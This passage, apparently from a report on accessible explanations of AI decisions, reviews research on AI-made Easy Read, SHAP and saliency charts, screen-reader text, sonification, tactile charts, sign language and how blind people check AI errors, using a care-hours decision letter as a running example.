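Few organisations have the staff to write Easy Read by hand for everything they publish, let alone for every decision. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN), a US organisation run by autistic people, nonetheless opposes using generative AI for this work. In a 2025 statement, ASAN says its staff tested several models and all of them made big mistakes that changed the meaning. When staff asked one to lower the reading level of a text about autistic people's rights, it added sentences about rare and amazing talents. ASAN holds that autistic people have rights whether or not they are talented, so the addition undermined the text's argument.

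ASAN also argues that AI can't identify which ideas need more explanation, tends to write as if for children, and takes work from disabled people, some of whom can't get other jobs. ASAN accepts programs that flag difficult sentences, because a person still decides what to change.

Rylin Rodgers, Microsoft's director of disability policy, argues the opposite in *AI Can Create Plain-Language and Easy-Read Versions of Every Written Material*. Rodgers says a fixed document can't respond when a reader gets stuck. Someone reading a benefits guide can ask a chatbot what "means-tested" means, ask for an example, and then ask how the rule affects their own benefit, privately and at their own pace. Rodgers wants people to review AI drafts, especially on rights, benefits and legal matters, and wants disabled people to help design and test the tools.

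ASAN doesn't name the models it tested or say how many texts it tried. Its claim that an AI can't list the difficult words in a document is too strong, since a user can ask for such a list. Rodgers works for a company that sells one of the tools the article recommends, and supports the argument with conversations and examples but no comprehension test.

Rodgers used AI to generate an Easy Read version of the article, which is a useful test of the method. The original says that European law requires product instructions and documentation to be understandable, but the Easy Read version says the law covers "information" in general, which is a much broader right. The original also mentions that some organisations think nobody should use AI for accessible communication. The Easy Read version omits this but keeps the instructions for using Microsoft's Copilot, so readers with intellectual disabilities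 would not learn from it about a dispute that concerns them. It also advises them to keep asking questions until they "feel sure", which is not a reliable sign that they are right.

Kumar and colleagues found similar faults. They had GPT-4o simplify 12 documents, using a prompt based on disability-led guidelines, and asked five practitioners to review the results. The practitioners found missing definitions in 92% of the documents, accuracy problems in 42%, unsuitable structure in 33% and lost information in 25%. GPT-4o had defined none of the 54 technical terms they listed as needing explanation. In a summary of a bill, it replaced the legal definition of second-degree murder with "covers serious crimes like kidnapping, robbery, and more".

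GPT-4o is an old model, and tests by Van den Bulck and colleagues suggest that the best newer ones make fewer errors. Their output still needs checking, which takes time. One practitioner told Kumar and colleagues that AI saved them time on sentence structure, but they spent that time on verification and definitions. Another organisation stopped using AI for policy texts because checking the drafts took more effort than they saved.

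Software companies already sell AI tools for making Easy Read, but Krahn and Trollor (2026), in *Improving the health of people with intellectual disability*, say these tools have not yet been rigorously tested. Šveřepa and El Amrani think AI could reduce the number of jobs for editors with intellectual disabilities, or create more work for them as reviewers.

Rodgers is right about scale, and without an AI draft there is often no accessible version at all. But mistakes harm the reader, as ASAN points out. Someone who needs Easy Read usually can't check it against the original, so an error that a lawyer would spot in seconds may go unnoticed until a deadline has passed. AI drafting therefore makes most sense for long general documents, when the organisation has time for experts to check the facts and for paid reviewers with intellectual disabilities to go through the draft.

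Decision letters like Ana's, however, can use fixed sentences, as the plain letter does. Editors with intellectual disabilities can approve each sentence and its picture in advance, so every applicant could get an Easy Read letter on the same day as the standard one.

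## Using pictures, charts and interactive demonstrations

In an Easy Read letter, the sentences convey the meaning and the pictures support them. A chart conveys some of its meaning through length, position, colour or arrows, and readers who don't know these conventions will guess what they mean. Many of their guesses are predictable, so a designer can plan for them.

### What each form can show

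| Form | What it can show | A likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution bar chart | How far each input pushed one result up or down | Taking away a bar gives the result after a correction |
| SHAP summary plot | Scores for many people at once, with a row for each input and a dot for each person | The top row is the main reason for my own result |
| Saliency map | Which parts of an image influenced the output most | The model recognised what I see in the bright patch |
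| Decision tree | The exact questions that led to a result, if the model really is a tree | The first question mattered most |
| Icon array | A frequency, such as 12 coloured figures among 100 | The coloured figures are people like me |
| Flow diagram | The order of the steps and who carries them out | Every case goes through every box, including "staff review" |
| Comic | What a person can do, one action per panel | The character's result is a promise |

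The advice on icon arrays, flow diagrams and comics comes from ordinary design practice, and the experiments described below didn't test them. The three forms suit different parts of Ana's case. An icon array could show that staff changed the hours in 12 of 100 rechecked decisions. A comic could show a woman finding a mistake and phoning Sam, but if the last panel shows her with 27 hours, some readers will expect the same result.

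SHAP summary plots are the least suitable charts for lay readers. Each dot's position shows one person's score for an input, and its colour shows whether that person's value for the input was high or low. Readers have to combine the two for hundreds of dots and remember that the plot describes everyone, so it can't explain a single decision. Chromik notes in *Making SHAP Rap* that even machine-learning experts have difficulty interpreting SHAP charts.

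Saliency maps show where in an image a model responded but not what it detected there, so they are harder to interpret than they look. A bright patch over a mole could mean that the model responded to its colour, its border or a pen mark on the skin. The map may also be wrong. *Grounding Multimodal Large Language Models with Quantitative Skin Attributes* (2025) describes growing evidence that these maps are often unreliable in dermatology and that irrelevant image features can distort them. A caption naming the border as the reason would make the map more misleading unless someone had checked that the model uses the border.

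### Three ways to draw the same scores

Designers usually draw SHAP scores for a single result in one of three ways. In a bar chart, every bar starts from the same line. In a waterfall plot, the first bar starts at the average output, each later bar starts where the previous one ended, and the last bar ends at the result. A force plot puts all the inputs in one strip, with those that raise the output on one side and those that lower it on the other.

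*Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared the three chart types in two experiments with 546 people. The charts explained how 12 inputs, such as the crime rate and the number of rooms, contributed to the predicted prices of two Boston houses. Each person used two of the chart types and answered nine questions with each. The percentages below are the chances that a typical participant in the first experiment would answer correctly, calculated from the paper's regression coefficients.

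| Type of question | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs matter most | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Whether an input raises or lowers the price | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| What several inputs do together | 49% | 56% | 40% |

The force plot performed worst overall, although its disadvantage largely disappeared when people had used another chart first. The waterfall plot is designed to show how scores add up, but it had no clear advantage over plain bar charts, even on questions about adding up. Collaris and colleagues therefore tentatively recommend bar charts.

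The low scores in the second row partly reflect questions about what would happen to the price if an input increased. SHAP scores alone can't answer this, but 91% of participants expected the price to rise or fall. Ana makes the same mistake when she guesses 26 hours. Collaris and colleagues suspect that people relied on common sense, for instance by assuming that more crime must make a house cheaper.

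In the second experiment, the researchers changed the waterfall plot to read from top to bottom and moved inputs that raise the price to the right side of the force plot. Accuracy hardly changed. A clearer layout can't help readers much if they misunderstand what a score is.

Collaris and colleagues generalize too far when they say their recommendation applies regardless of visual literacy, cognitive skill or experience with AI. They recruited only people with at least a bachelor's degree and no visual impairment, and participants rated their own skills.

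### A chart of Ana's hours

The chart's starting value is the most important choice. Starting from the average applicant's 28 hours can lead readers to guess 26. The chart could instead start from 29 hours, the figure for an otherwise average applicant who needs help with dressing. Taking away the dressing bar then gives the correct 27. This works only for the dressing entry, and only because the tool adds up its inputs. For a more complicated tool, the operator should leave out the bars and show the results of two runs, 22 hours and 27 hours.

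The bars are in the same order as the sentences in the letter, so Ana can match each bar to a sentence. The side of the line a bar is on shows whether its value is negative or positive, and the words "fewer" and "more" repeat this because a minus sign is easy to miss. The labels state what is in her record, because "Dressing" alone could mean that she needs help or that she doesn't.

As Collaris and colleagues point out, standard SHAP charts use red for inputs that raise the output and blue for those that lower it. In Ana's chart, the only red bar would be the one that gave her an extra hour. That seems to clash with what people expect. In *A Mobile Application Front-End for Presenting Explainable AI Results* (2026), 12 people tested an app for estimating diabetes risk, and some got the main message by treating red as danger and green as good. Ana's chart uses a different shade for each side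 and would still make sense in black and white.

```
Starting point: 29 hours
(someone who needs help with dressing and is otherwise average)

What your record says         fewer | more
You can dress without help    █████ |        5 fewer
You live with a relative        ███ |        3 fewer
You have seizures at night          | ▒      1 more

Your hours: 22
```

Under the chart, the operator repeats the letter's sentence about the 27 hours. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes pairing explanations in this way, so that the second corrects a false idea the first may give. The repeated sentence also stops Ana from treating the bar for living with a relative like the bar for dressing, because only dressing has such a sentence.

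The next chart uses the original scores, and every number in it is right.

```
WHY YOU LOST 6 HOURS

Start      ████████  28
Dressing       ████  -4
Relative    ███      -3
Seizures    █        +1
Result     ██        22

           20      28
```

The title, the word "Start" and the −4 mislead Ana in the same ways as the first draft of her letter. The bar for seizures looks like the bars for the two reductions, so she may think her seizures counted against her. Because the scale begins at 20, the bar for her result of 22 hours is a quarter as long as the bar for the average of 28, although 22 is 79% of 28.

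### Pictures, words or both?

*Visual, textual or hybrid* (Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert, 2021) found that lay readers preferred visual explanations but understood them significantly less well than textual ones. Adding text to the visual explanations improved their understanding and didn't make the explanations harder to use.

*Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023) tested explanations of a simulated self-driving car and found the opposite mismatch between preference and accuracy. Its 231 online participants watched short clips and predicted the car's next moves, first without an explanation and then with one. The explanation set out the car's rules as a decision tree, as program code, or in one of two text versions. Out of four predictions, people given the tree got about one more right than people given text, but participants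 rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree. Those with little experience of computing did relatively better with the simplified text, so the tree's advantage may not hold for someone like Ana.

The task may explain part of the difference between these two studies. A tree suits the task of predicting a car's next move because the reader can answer each question from the clip and follow the branches to the end. *Beyond One Output* (2026) also found that the better format depended on the task when it compared two ways of showing a language model's many possible answers. A graph helped people judge which of two sets of answers was more varied, while a plain list helped them understand a single set. In the single-set task, people's preferences had only a weak, statistically insignificant link with their accuracy.

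Other comparisons favour words. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), 30 mostly young adults preferred explanations in language to feature-importance maps and decision trees. They were also less likely to go along with the AI inappropriately when given language than when given the maps. But *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024) found no difference between text and graphs for non-experts.

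*Explaining Facial Expression Recognition* (Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 280 people looked at 28 photographs of faces and predicted which of seven emotions a piece of software would name. The software was wrong on half of the photographs. One group had no explanation, and three groups saw LIME, SHAP or saliency images. The other groups saw the names of facial movements (such as "nose wrinkled"), outlines of those movements on the face, or both. The names improved people's understanding of the software, with or without the outlines.

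The words and pictures differed in content as well as format, because "nose wrinkled" names a movement while a heat map only marks an area. The words may also have revealed part of the answer, because the second neural network that produced them had the software's predicted emotion as one of its inputs.

Text can also be the most misleading format. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a 2026 study in which non-experts judged whether moles were cancerous. They saw the AI's prediction alone or with similar images, a heat map, or a language model's explanation. Every version made them more accurate, largely because they deferred to a model that was usually right. They deferred most when given the language model's explanation, which also made them more confident in their wrong answers. This seems to conflict with the study of 30 young adults. The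 results may differ because lay people can't check a statement about a mole, however clear it is.

Many operators will want to put text beside a SHAP chart because this makes lay readers feel better informed, as Truss and colleagues found and *ContextualSHAP* (2025) confirms. Operators still need to test whether readers understand the combination, and asking readers whether they trust the result is a poor substitute.

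*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of studies with 818 non-experts. Participants looked at charts from five explanation tools, including SHAP and LIME, and answered questions such as whether the model would approve a loan and which facts pushed it towards "no". The models were biased, and the better people understood them, the less they trusted them, mainly because they noticed the bias. Explicitly stating the size of each input's effect improved understanding and helped people detect unfairness. Redesigning a chart to make the bias less noticeable raised trust, although the model was just as unfair as before. An operator who chooses the draft chart that people trust most could therefore choose the one that hides the most bias.

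### Demonstrations that people can operate

An explorable explanation combines text and pictures with something the reader can change. Two well-known examples are free web pages from researchers at Georgia Tech.

CNN Explainer shows how a small neural network sorts pictures into ten categories. The user chooses or uploads a picture and clicks on any unit in the network to see its calculation. The page shows a small grid of numbers sliding across the picture and producing one dot of the next layer at each position. Users can see that the network works by arithmetic on pixels, without anything like a person's idea of a dog or a bus. The page is for students, and its developers evaluated it by observing students and collecting their opinions.

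Transformer Explainer runs GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in the browser. The user types the start of a sentence and sees the likely next pieces of text, each with its probability. A slider called "temperature" makes unlikely pieces more or less likely to be chosen. A few minutes with the slider could teach a lay reader why a chatbot gives different answers to the same question. The page doesn't cover the later training on good answers, which GPT-2 never had. Most of the diagram shows matrix calculations that lay readers don't need. The paper that introduced the tool left user studies for future work.

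*TofuML* (Kawabe, Fukuda and colleagues, 2025) replaces the screen with a toy, a small box on wheels that learns to respond to sounds. A paper mat has six areas, each for one action, such as going forward, shaking or lighting up. To teach the box to go forward when it hears a clap, the user puts it on the "go forward" area, presses record and claps, then repeats this a few times. After recording other sounds for other actions, the user presses a button to train the model. The box then listens and carries out the action it rates most probable. If it gets a sound wrong, the user can record more examples and train it again.

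This demonstration teaches people that a model learns from examples and that poor examples produce poor results, but it can also mislead them. The box records for one second at a time and takes about three more seconds to act, so someone who claps and then speaks may see it respond to the clap and think it is responding to the voice.

Kawabe and colleagues first compared the toy with a screen version in a laboratory study with 19 people. On a scale from −2 (the screen was better) to +2 (the toy was better), ratings averaged 1.89 for the pleasure of watching the output, 0.79 for learning about AI and −0.11 for ease of use. The researchers then took the toy to a science museum, where 41 visitors aged 2 to 53 spent an average of 18 minutes with it. Most agreed that they had learned about AI. These ratings of perceived understanding don't show what anyone learned. The researchers didn't score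 the models that people built in the laboratory, because everyone had chosen a different task. One museum visitor said that the box "felt similar to a human", an impression that a lesson on machine learning shouldn't give.

Solano-Kamaiko, Mishra and colleagues, in *Explorable Explainable AI* (2024), tried the approach with community health workers in rural India, many of whom had little experience with digital technology. The workers used a prototype that predicted child malnutrition, with explorable explanations. In interviews, the researchers found that the explanations changed the workers' informal theories about how AI works and made them better able to contest its decisions. These effects are closer to what Ana needs than enjoyment or ease of use. But interviews can't show how often the workers would catch a wrong prediction in their daily work. The researchers also found that the workers'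 understanding of AI depended partly on their social and political surroundings, and no interface can change those surroundings by itself.

Designers can treat a demonstration as a lesson and test what people learn from it. Sneirson, Chai and Howley (2024), in *A Learning Approach for Increasing AI Literacy Via XAI in Informal Settings*, surveyed and interviewed people who build interactive explanations, and argue that methods from the science of learning would help these builders define and assess what their work achieves. For TofuML, a designer might decide that users should learn why uneven numbers of training examples cause mistakes. The designer could then describe a box trained on ten claps and one whistle, and ask people before and after the session which sound it would be more likely to get wrong.

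### When the picture is the barrier

A visual explanation can exclude people who see well but have trouble telling some colours apart. About one man in twelve and one woman in two hundred have some form of red-green colour blindness, so they may not be able to read a chart that relies on red for danger and green for good. Red and blue are usually easier for them to tell apart, but can look almost the same on a black-and-white printout. Printing a draft in grey is a quick way to check whether the colours are still distinct.

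For people with low vision, a chart's layout matters as much as the size of its print. Someone who magnifies a screen four times sees only a sixteenth of it at once. If the key is far from the bars, they have to remember one while searching for the other, so labels should go beside the bars and the main result in the heading. Web accessibility standards also set a minimum contrast of 3 to 1 between the meaningful parts of a graphic and the colours next to them. Readers who can't see the chart at all need the same information in words, sound or touch.

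Shapes that stand close together make each other harder to recognise. This effect, called crowding, especially affects people who have lost their central vision and rely on the edges of their sight. Enlarging a whole bar chart may not be enough, so the designer should also use fewer bars and leave wider gaps. Fewer bars also help people with attention or memory difficulties.

Animation makes readers remember one picture while looking at the next. It makes some people dizzy, and rapid flashing can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. An animated explanation should start only when the reader asks for it, have a pause button, and come with a still-picture version. Physical devices need similar care. A participant in the TofuML study worried that the moving box would fall or bump into things, and a museum visitor found its vibration hard to notice.

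Pictograms can confuse readers because the person who chose the picture already knows what it means. A robot's face beside the word "computer" could make a reader think a robot will come to the house. In Ana's Easy Read letter, a bed and a moon stand for seizures at night, but a reader who relies on the picture will probably think she gets extra hours for going to bed. The operator can catch this by covering the words and asking several people with intellectual disabilities what each picture means. If nobody says "seizure", a photograph of something Ana uses for her seizures, such as a bed alarm, may work better.

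## Making explanations usable by blind, deaf and deafblind people

Suppose Ana is blind and the operator emails her the letter with the bar chart of her hours. Her screen reader reads the text aloud, but at the chart she may hear only the word "image" before the next paragraph.

### What a screen reader does with a page

A screen reader speaks the elements of a page one at a time, following the order of the underlying code rather than the visual layout. This turns a chart into a sequence, but *Rich Screen Reader Experiences for Accessible Data Visualization* (2022) points out that blind readers, like sighted readers, want an overview first and comparisons afterwards. Users can jump by keyboard between headings or list items only if the writer marked them up in the code. The keyboard command for headings skips text that is only large and bold.

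If the chart is a picture, Ana depends on its alternative text (alt text), the description the writer attaches for her screen reader to read instead. If the software draws the chart from separate elements, she may hear only the labels, as a string of unconnected numbers. If the bars are made of block characters, she may hear "full block" five times.

Tables work better, because correct markup lets her hear the row and column names with each number. But when comparing Ana's hours before and after a correction, a listener has to remember each number until hearing the one to compare it with, while a sighted reader sees at once that only the dressing row changes.

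Saliency maps are the hardest to replace because of the perceptual gap that Choudhury describes. Saying that the system focused on the upper left of a picture means little to someone who can't see it, and naming what is under the bright patch is only a guess at what the model detected. A better format doesn't solve the separate problem of checking an AI's description of a photograph.

### Replacing Ana's chart with words

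The writer starts with one or two sentences giving the result and the main reason for it. The values come next, in an order meaningful to the listener, such as largest effect first or, for a forecast, by date. The listener can press a button to get everything else.

Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, interviewed six people who use AI tools with a screen reader. One asked for a short description with a "tell me more" option. Another complained that apps describe a whole scene, including the table, when the user wants to know about one object. The "tell me more" button should therefore explain more about the decision, not describe the colours of the bars in a chart.

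The writer then marks up the headings, lists and table headers, and checks that the keyboard alone can reach and open the button. The writer also checks the wording by ear. One participant in *Accessible Text Descriptions for UpSet Plots* (2025) noted that a sighted reader skims over "281" while a screen reader pronounces all of "two hundred and eighty-one". Some screen readers skip a hyphen used as a minus sign, so they would read "-5 hours" as "5 hours". Writing "5 fewer hours" avoids this.

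The alt text for Ana's chart might read:

> This bar chart shows what affected your 22 hours of care a week. According to your record, you can dress without help, and this lowered your hours most. Living with a relative also lowered them. Having seizures at night raised them slightly.

This loses the size of each effect. Alt text also can't contain headings or a list, so it is awkward for Ana to go back to one part of it. A short list on the page solves both problems:

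> **How the tool worked out your hours**
>
> - The tool starts with 29 hours, for someone who needs help with dressing and is otherwise average.
> - You can dress without help, so it takes away 5 hours. That makes 24.
> - You live with a relative, so it takes away 3 hours. That makes 21.
> - You have seizures at night, so it adds 1 hour. That makes 22.
>
> If your record said that you need help with dressing, the tool would give you 27 hours.

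The running totals save Ana from doing the sum in her head. She still loses the view of all the bars at once, which hardly matters with three entries but would with thirty. With the list there, the alt text can be just "Bar chart. The list below gives the same information", so she doesn't have to hear everything twice.

A recording of someone reading the list would suit a person who doesn't use a screen reader, but the listener couldn't jump to the second item, check how to spell Sam's surname or copy the phone number.

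### Who should write the description?

People who know how to write alt text often don't know the subject they are describing. In *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures Using Generative AI*, Raees, Iwamoto and colleagues (2026) asked 12 university disability staff to describe figures from human-computer interaction research, first alone and then with GPT-4o. Eleven specialists in that field rated the AI-assisted descriptions higher for accuracy (4.27 against 3.73 out of 5) and clarity (4.24 against 3.60).

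Everyone worked unaided first, so practice may account for some of the gain. Staff asked the AI for an improvement in fewer than one in ten of their requests, and one description they accepted gave the wrong location for devices. No blind people judged whether the descriptions helped.

The scoring scheme draws on earlier work that divides descriptions into four levels: the type of figure and its parts, the numbers, the overall pattern, and what the figure means in context. "A bar chart with three bars" belongs to the first level, which is the easiest to write but the least useful to Ana, because she needs the numbers and what they mean for her.

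In *From Plots to Words*, Keleşoğlu, Sobczak and Domańska (2026) built a system that explains forecasts of computer workloads in text a screen reader can speak. A language model writes each explanation from the forecast, its plot, the SHAP scores and an estimate of uncertainty. An AI judge scored these explanations up to 32% higher than text written from the forecast numbers alone. But GPT-5 mini wrote the numbers-only text, while the larger GPT-5.2 wrote the explanations that used plots, so some of the gain may come from the better model. The researchers call tests with screen-reader users the essential next step.

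### A prototype that blind people tried

Peixoto and colleagues consulted blind people after searching for studies from 2019 to 2024 that had evaluated XAI with users. Of 523 papers, they kept 121 after reading titles and abstracts and 79 after reading the full texts. SHAP appeared in 33 of the 79 and LIME in 30.

Of the 79 studies that Peixoto and colleagues reviewed, only three mentioned accessibility, and they focused mainly on colour blindness. One of the three included participants who reported a visual impairment and rated how much it affected their vision. That study's researchers said they could identify no resulting bias, but gave few further details. Peixoto and colleagues found no other study that included disabled people. Disabled people may have taken part in other studies without being asked about disability, but the researchers could not then have checked whether the explanations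 worked for them.

The team then built a web page that predicts traffic flow from road sensors. They worked with CNIB, Canada's national blindness organisation, to invent a user called Caroline, a traffic manager who has been blind from birth. Caroline can choose a simplified or detailed explanation from LIME or SHAP. The simplified versions are bar charts of how much each input matters. The detailed LIME version adds a table of the inputs' values. The detailed SHAP version plots many separate predictions, and users can step through the points by keyboard and hear a sound for each one.

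Six accessibility experts, some of them with sight loss, reviewed the page. They mainly asked for a written description beside every chart. The team also removed a "negative" label that LIME's standard chart showed even when no input had lowered the prediction.

Ten people with sight loss signed up to try the result in an hour-long online session. Four came, and one left because of technical trouble. Of the other three, two were blind and one used a magnifier. One struggled with the detailed SHAP version despite its description. Another found the table in the detailed LIME version readable but said its significance was often unclear to people who are completely blind. All three agreed that the detailed versions contained more information and the simplified ones gave a better overall understanding. They preferred paragraphs or short points to complex charts, and found tables hard to picture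 even when they heard the row headers.

Three people are enough to find a barrier but too few to show how common it is. If even one experienced screen-reader user can't make sense of a table, the designer has something to fix. These three discussed the page together, and even if they had been a random sample answering separately, their agreement would be compatible with only about 30% of such users sharing their view. They gave opinions, including on what Caroline would prefer, and nobody scored their answers as right or wrong. Peixoto and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

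Another weakness of the comparison is that simplified SHAP showed the average importance of each input across many predictions, while LIME explained a single prediction. The versions therefore differed in what they explained as well as in detail. From the description of simplified LIME, users could learn that a higher bar means greater importance, but not which input had the highest bar. The description of detailed LIME included this, with scores of 1778.71 for occupancy (how full the road was) and 1336.19 for speed. A more useful text would combine the two: "The system predicts 5,558 vehicles an hour. How full the road is mattered most, and speed came second."

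### Turning scores into sound

Sonification means using sound other than speech to convey data. *Open Your Ears and Take a Look* (Enge, Elmquist and colleagues, 2024) describes five techniques. Parameter mapping, by far the most common in the work reviewed, assigns each value to a property of a sound, such as pitch or loudness. The paper counts sound as sonification only if a written rule always turns the same data into the same sound, so a gloomy chord that an editor adds to bad news would not qualify.

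Pitch is the usual way to represent values in sound, with higher notes for higher values. Its weakness for attribution scores is that few listeners can tell from a single note whether a value is above or below zero. *Accessible Fine-grained Data Representation via Spatial Audio* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses direction instead. Through headphones, a sound straight ahead means zero, one to the left means a negative value and one to the right means a positive value. The scale runs from −10 to 10, with 9 degrees for each unit. Ana would hear dressing 45 degrees to her left, living with a relative 27 degrees to her left, and seizures 9 degrees to her right.

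In a test with 26 people, ten of them blind or with low vision, direction was significantly better than pitch for recognising signs and exact values, while pitch was better for comparing two values. The paper's abstract reports similar results for trends, but its introduction reports a significant advantage for direction. Using direction also depends on comparing what reaches each ear, so it won't suit someone who hears with only one.

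Ana can't tell from either method which sound belongs to dressing. *Speech-based Mark for Data Sonification* (Zhao, Lu and Nacenta, 2024) puts the data into the spoken label by varying its pitch, speed or voice. In one example, a voice names the places where cars come from, at a higher pitch for places that produced more models. Similarly, "you can dress without help" could be spoken in a lower voice than "you have seizures at night". The paper demonstrates the method on three examples but does not test it with listeners. A lower voice might also make the sentence sound like a reprimand.

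For a single letter, the spoken words "5 fewer hours" are clearer than any tone, and Ana doesn't have to learn a code. Sonification makes more sense for someone like Caroline, who would hear hundreds of predictions a week and could learn what the sounds mean.

When the AI's input is a sound, the explanation can be an extract from it. Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, trained a second network to pick out the parts of a recording that led a classifier to its answer. The network learns to keep the parts that leave the classifier confident and discard the rest. If the classifier detects a dog in a noisy street, the user can listen to the extract and judge whether it contains barking. This could help blind people, who can't use a heat map drawn over a plot of frequencies.

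Fifteen listeners rated such extracts from 0 to 100, and the study reports no disabled participants. An adjustment for better sound quality raised the average rating on one set of recordings from 64 to 67. In a separate test on similar mixed recordings, the classifier gave its original answer from the extract alone 81% of the time without the adjustment and 74% with it, so a designer who went by the ratings would choose the less faithful version.

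### Charts that people read by touch

Swell paper is the cheapest way to make a raised chart. The operator prints the chart on it in black and then heats it, which makes the black parts rise by up to half a millimetre. In *They Aren't Built For Me*, Khalaila, Harrison and colleagues (2025) paid about $2.75 per chart.

Eleven blind or low-vision people, most of them experienced with tactile graphics, judged how large one marked shape was compared with another. Participants were most accurate with the lengths of bars that shared a baseline, followed by stacked bars, pie chart angles and bubble areas. Earlier studies found the same order for sighted people. Many participants measured a bar by holding thumb and forefinger apart like calipers, then moving the hand to the next bar. They found it hard to tell 70% from 75%, and gaps between bars could feel like bars.

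Ana's chart is within these limits, since its bars stand for 5, 3 and 1 hours. If the bars had a notch for every hour, she could count the hours instead of measuring the bars. Blind advisers liked countable bars like these when He, McCracken and colleagues (2025) designed the 3D-printed charts in *Using Tactile Charts to Support Comprehension and Learning of Complex Visualizations*.

He and colleagues then tested whether touching a chart helps people learn how that type of chart works. Twelve blind braille readers studied one complex chart type with a printed model and instructions, and another with instructions alone. Ten preferred having the model, and on average participants rated it 4.67 out of 5 for helping them understand the chart type. But 31% of their answers about the chart type were fully correct with the model and 33% without it, a difference of one answer in 36. They did slightly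 better with the model on general questions about new data (92% against 83%) and slightly worse on recalling facts. The sample is too small to rule out a real benefit, but the scores improved much less than the participants' ratings would suggest.

Few studies have compared touch and sound directly. In *Sensing the Shape of Data*, Kamath, Khan and colleagues (2025) had seven blind or low-vision people judge the shapes of charts from swell paper, from patterns on a braille display and from sound. Participants were most accurate with the braille display and fastest with sound, but seven people are too few to establish which format is better.

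Newer systems use each sense for a different purpose. In *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026), 14 blind or low-vision people explored a map on a laptop trackpad, using sound and vibration to find places and speech to learn what they were. *Supporting Multimodal Data Interaction on Refreshable Tactile Displays* (2026) describes a board of moving pins that draws a chart under the user's fingers while a camera-like sensor tracks their hands. The user can touch a bar and ask a chatbot about it, and the chatbot answers through the pins, braille and speech. Boards like this are expensive and can show only coarse images.

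All these studies of touch and data sonification used ordinary charts, maps or numbers. They can guide the design of an AI explanation, but they don't show whether someone like Ana would understand that correcting one entry brings her 27 hours.

### Signed explanations and captions

Many deaf people read a plain-English letter as easily as anyone else, especially those who lost their hearing as adults. But written English may be a second language for someone who grew up signing. British Sign Language has its own grammar and word order, and a deaf child has to learn to read a language they have never fully heard. For these readers, Easy Read is a poor substitute for a signed version, because it removes ideas when the difficulty is with English.

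To make a signed version, the operator first explains the decision to a qualified translator, preferably a deaf one, so that the translator can convey its meaning rather than translate word for word. They agree how to sign terms such as "record" and "average applicant", since fingerspelling them doesn't explain what they mean. A second signer who hasn't seen the letter watches the video and reports what Ana should do and what would happen if her record changed. If the signer has misunderstood, for example by answering "26 hours", the translator redoes the translation.

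A sign language video has to show the signer's face clearly. In British and American Sign Language, raised eyebrows help to mark an "if", so a tiny picture or a stiff animated signer could make "if your record said that you need help" look like a statement that it does. The video also needs a pause button and on-screen text for names, dates and numbers. Pre-recorded clips could cover the fixed sentences in a decision letter, but signers often assign people and things to points in space and refer back to those points, which may not match between separate clips.

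Captions serve deaf people who read well and don't sign. Viewers can't read captions and watch an animated chart at the same time, so the chart should stay still until the caption has finished. The letter should also offer a text number or video relay service, because "call Sam" excludes many deaf people.

If Ana is deaf and reads automatic captions of what Sam says, the captions are AI output too. Speech recognition software can calculate a confidence score for each word, and an app can underline or fade the doubtful ones. These marks show Ana which words to check with Sam, but the score reflects how well a word fits the sound and the sentence, so a wrong word can still score high. For example, "You can't appeal after 28 March" may appear as "You can appeal after 28 March" with nothing underlined, so Sam should type the deadline even if the app marks doubtful words. Frequent marks also draw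 Ana's eyes away from Sam's face. To test such a display, researchers would have to plant errors, some of them unmarked, and count how many of the errors deaf readers catch.

There is little research on explanations for deaf people, and none of the 79 evaluations that Peixoto and colleagues reviewed reported deaf or deafblind participants. The advice above on signing and captions comes from translation and accessibility practice. A useful first study would give deaf signers the same decision in writing and in sign, and ask them to predict what effect a correction would have on the decision.

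### Deafblind readers

Most deafblind people have some sight or hearing, so large print or a clear recording may be enough. Others read braille, or follow signing by placing their hands on the signer's. Someone who was born deaf and lost their sight later may know sign language best, so reading braille means reading English, their second language, in a script they learned as an adult.

Reading by touch is slow, so order and length matter even more than in speech. A common type of braille display shows 40 characters at a time, so "You will get 22 hours of care a week from 1 March" doesn't fit on one line, but "22 hours a week from 1 March" does. The deadline, the contact and the entry about dressing can each go on their own line, with the reasons after them.

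The pin board with a chatbot could be promising for deafblind people, because it answers in braille as well as speech. But it takes spoken questions, so a person who doesn't speak would need to type them. For someone who uses hands-on signing, the operator should book an interpreter for a meeting with Sam. The 28 days for requesting a change should start from that meeting.

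## Helping people question an AI system and detect its errors

A blind person whose phone reads a letter aloud can't look at the letter to check whether the phone got it right. *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) describes someone whose app said that some paperwork was due by 1 October. The document said "10/01", which meant 10 January. The app's sentence sounded normal, so nothing in it would have warned the listener.

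Choudhury asks how people can contest an AI's errors when they can't perceive the original material. For example, a heat map over a date wouldn't help them, even if an app described the map aloud.

Explaining how the system got from the image to the sentence would have helped. If it had said "The page shows 10/01, which I read as 1 October", the listener could have questioned the conversion without seeing the page. To help someone catch an error, an explanation has to mention something they can test. Choudhury draws a related distinction between the parts of a description that people can verify with another sense and the parts they can't. A blind person can feel the shape of a bottle but not its colour. Context matters too, since people know what is in the background of a photo taken at home but not of one taken on an unfamiliar street.

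People who use AI to detect sounds have the same problem. Alharbi and colleagues cite research in which deaf and hard-of-hearing people asked hearing people they trusted whether a sound alert was false.

### How blind people check AI now

Alharbi and colleagues interviewed 26 blind and low-vision people in the United States in 2023. Adnin and Das interviewed 19 more a few months later for *I look at it as the king of knowledge* (2024). These participants, and the six people who spoke to Sakib and colleagues, had worked out many of their own ways to check for AI errors.

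| Check | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Touch or sound | An app called a packet "possibly ice pop", but it felt like corn on the cob | Can't settle colours, print or what is in a photo |
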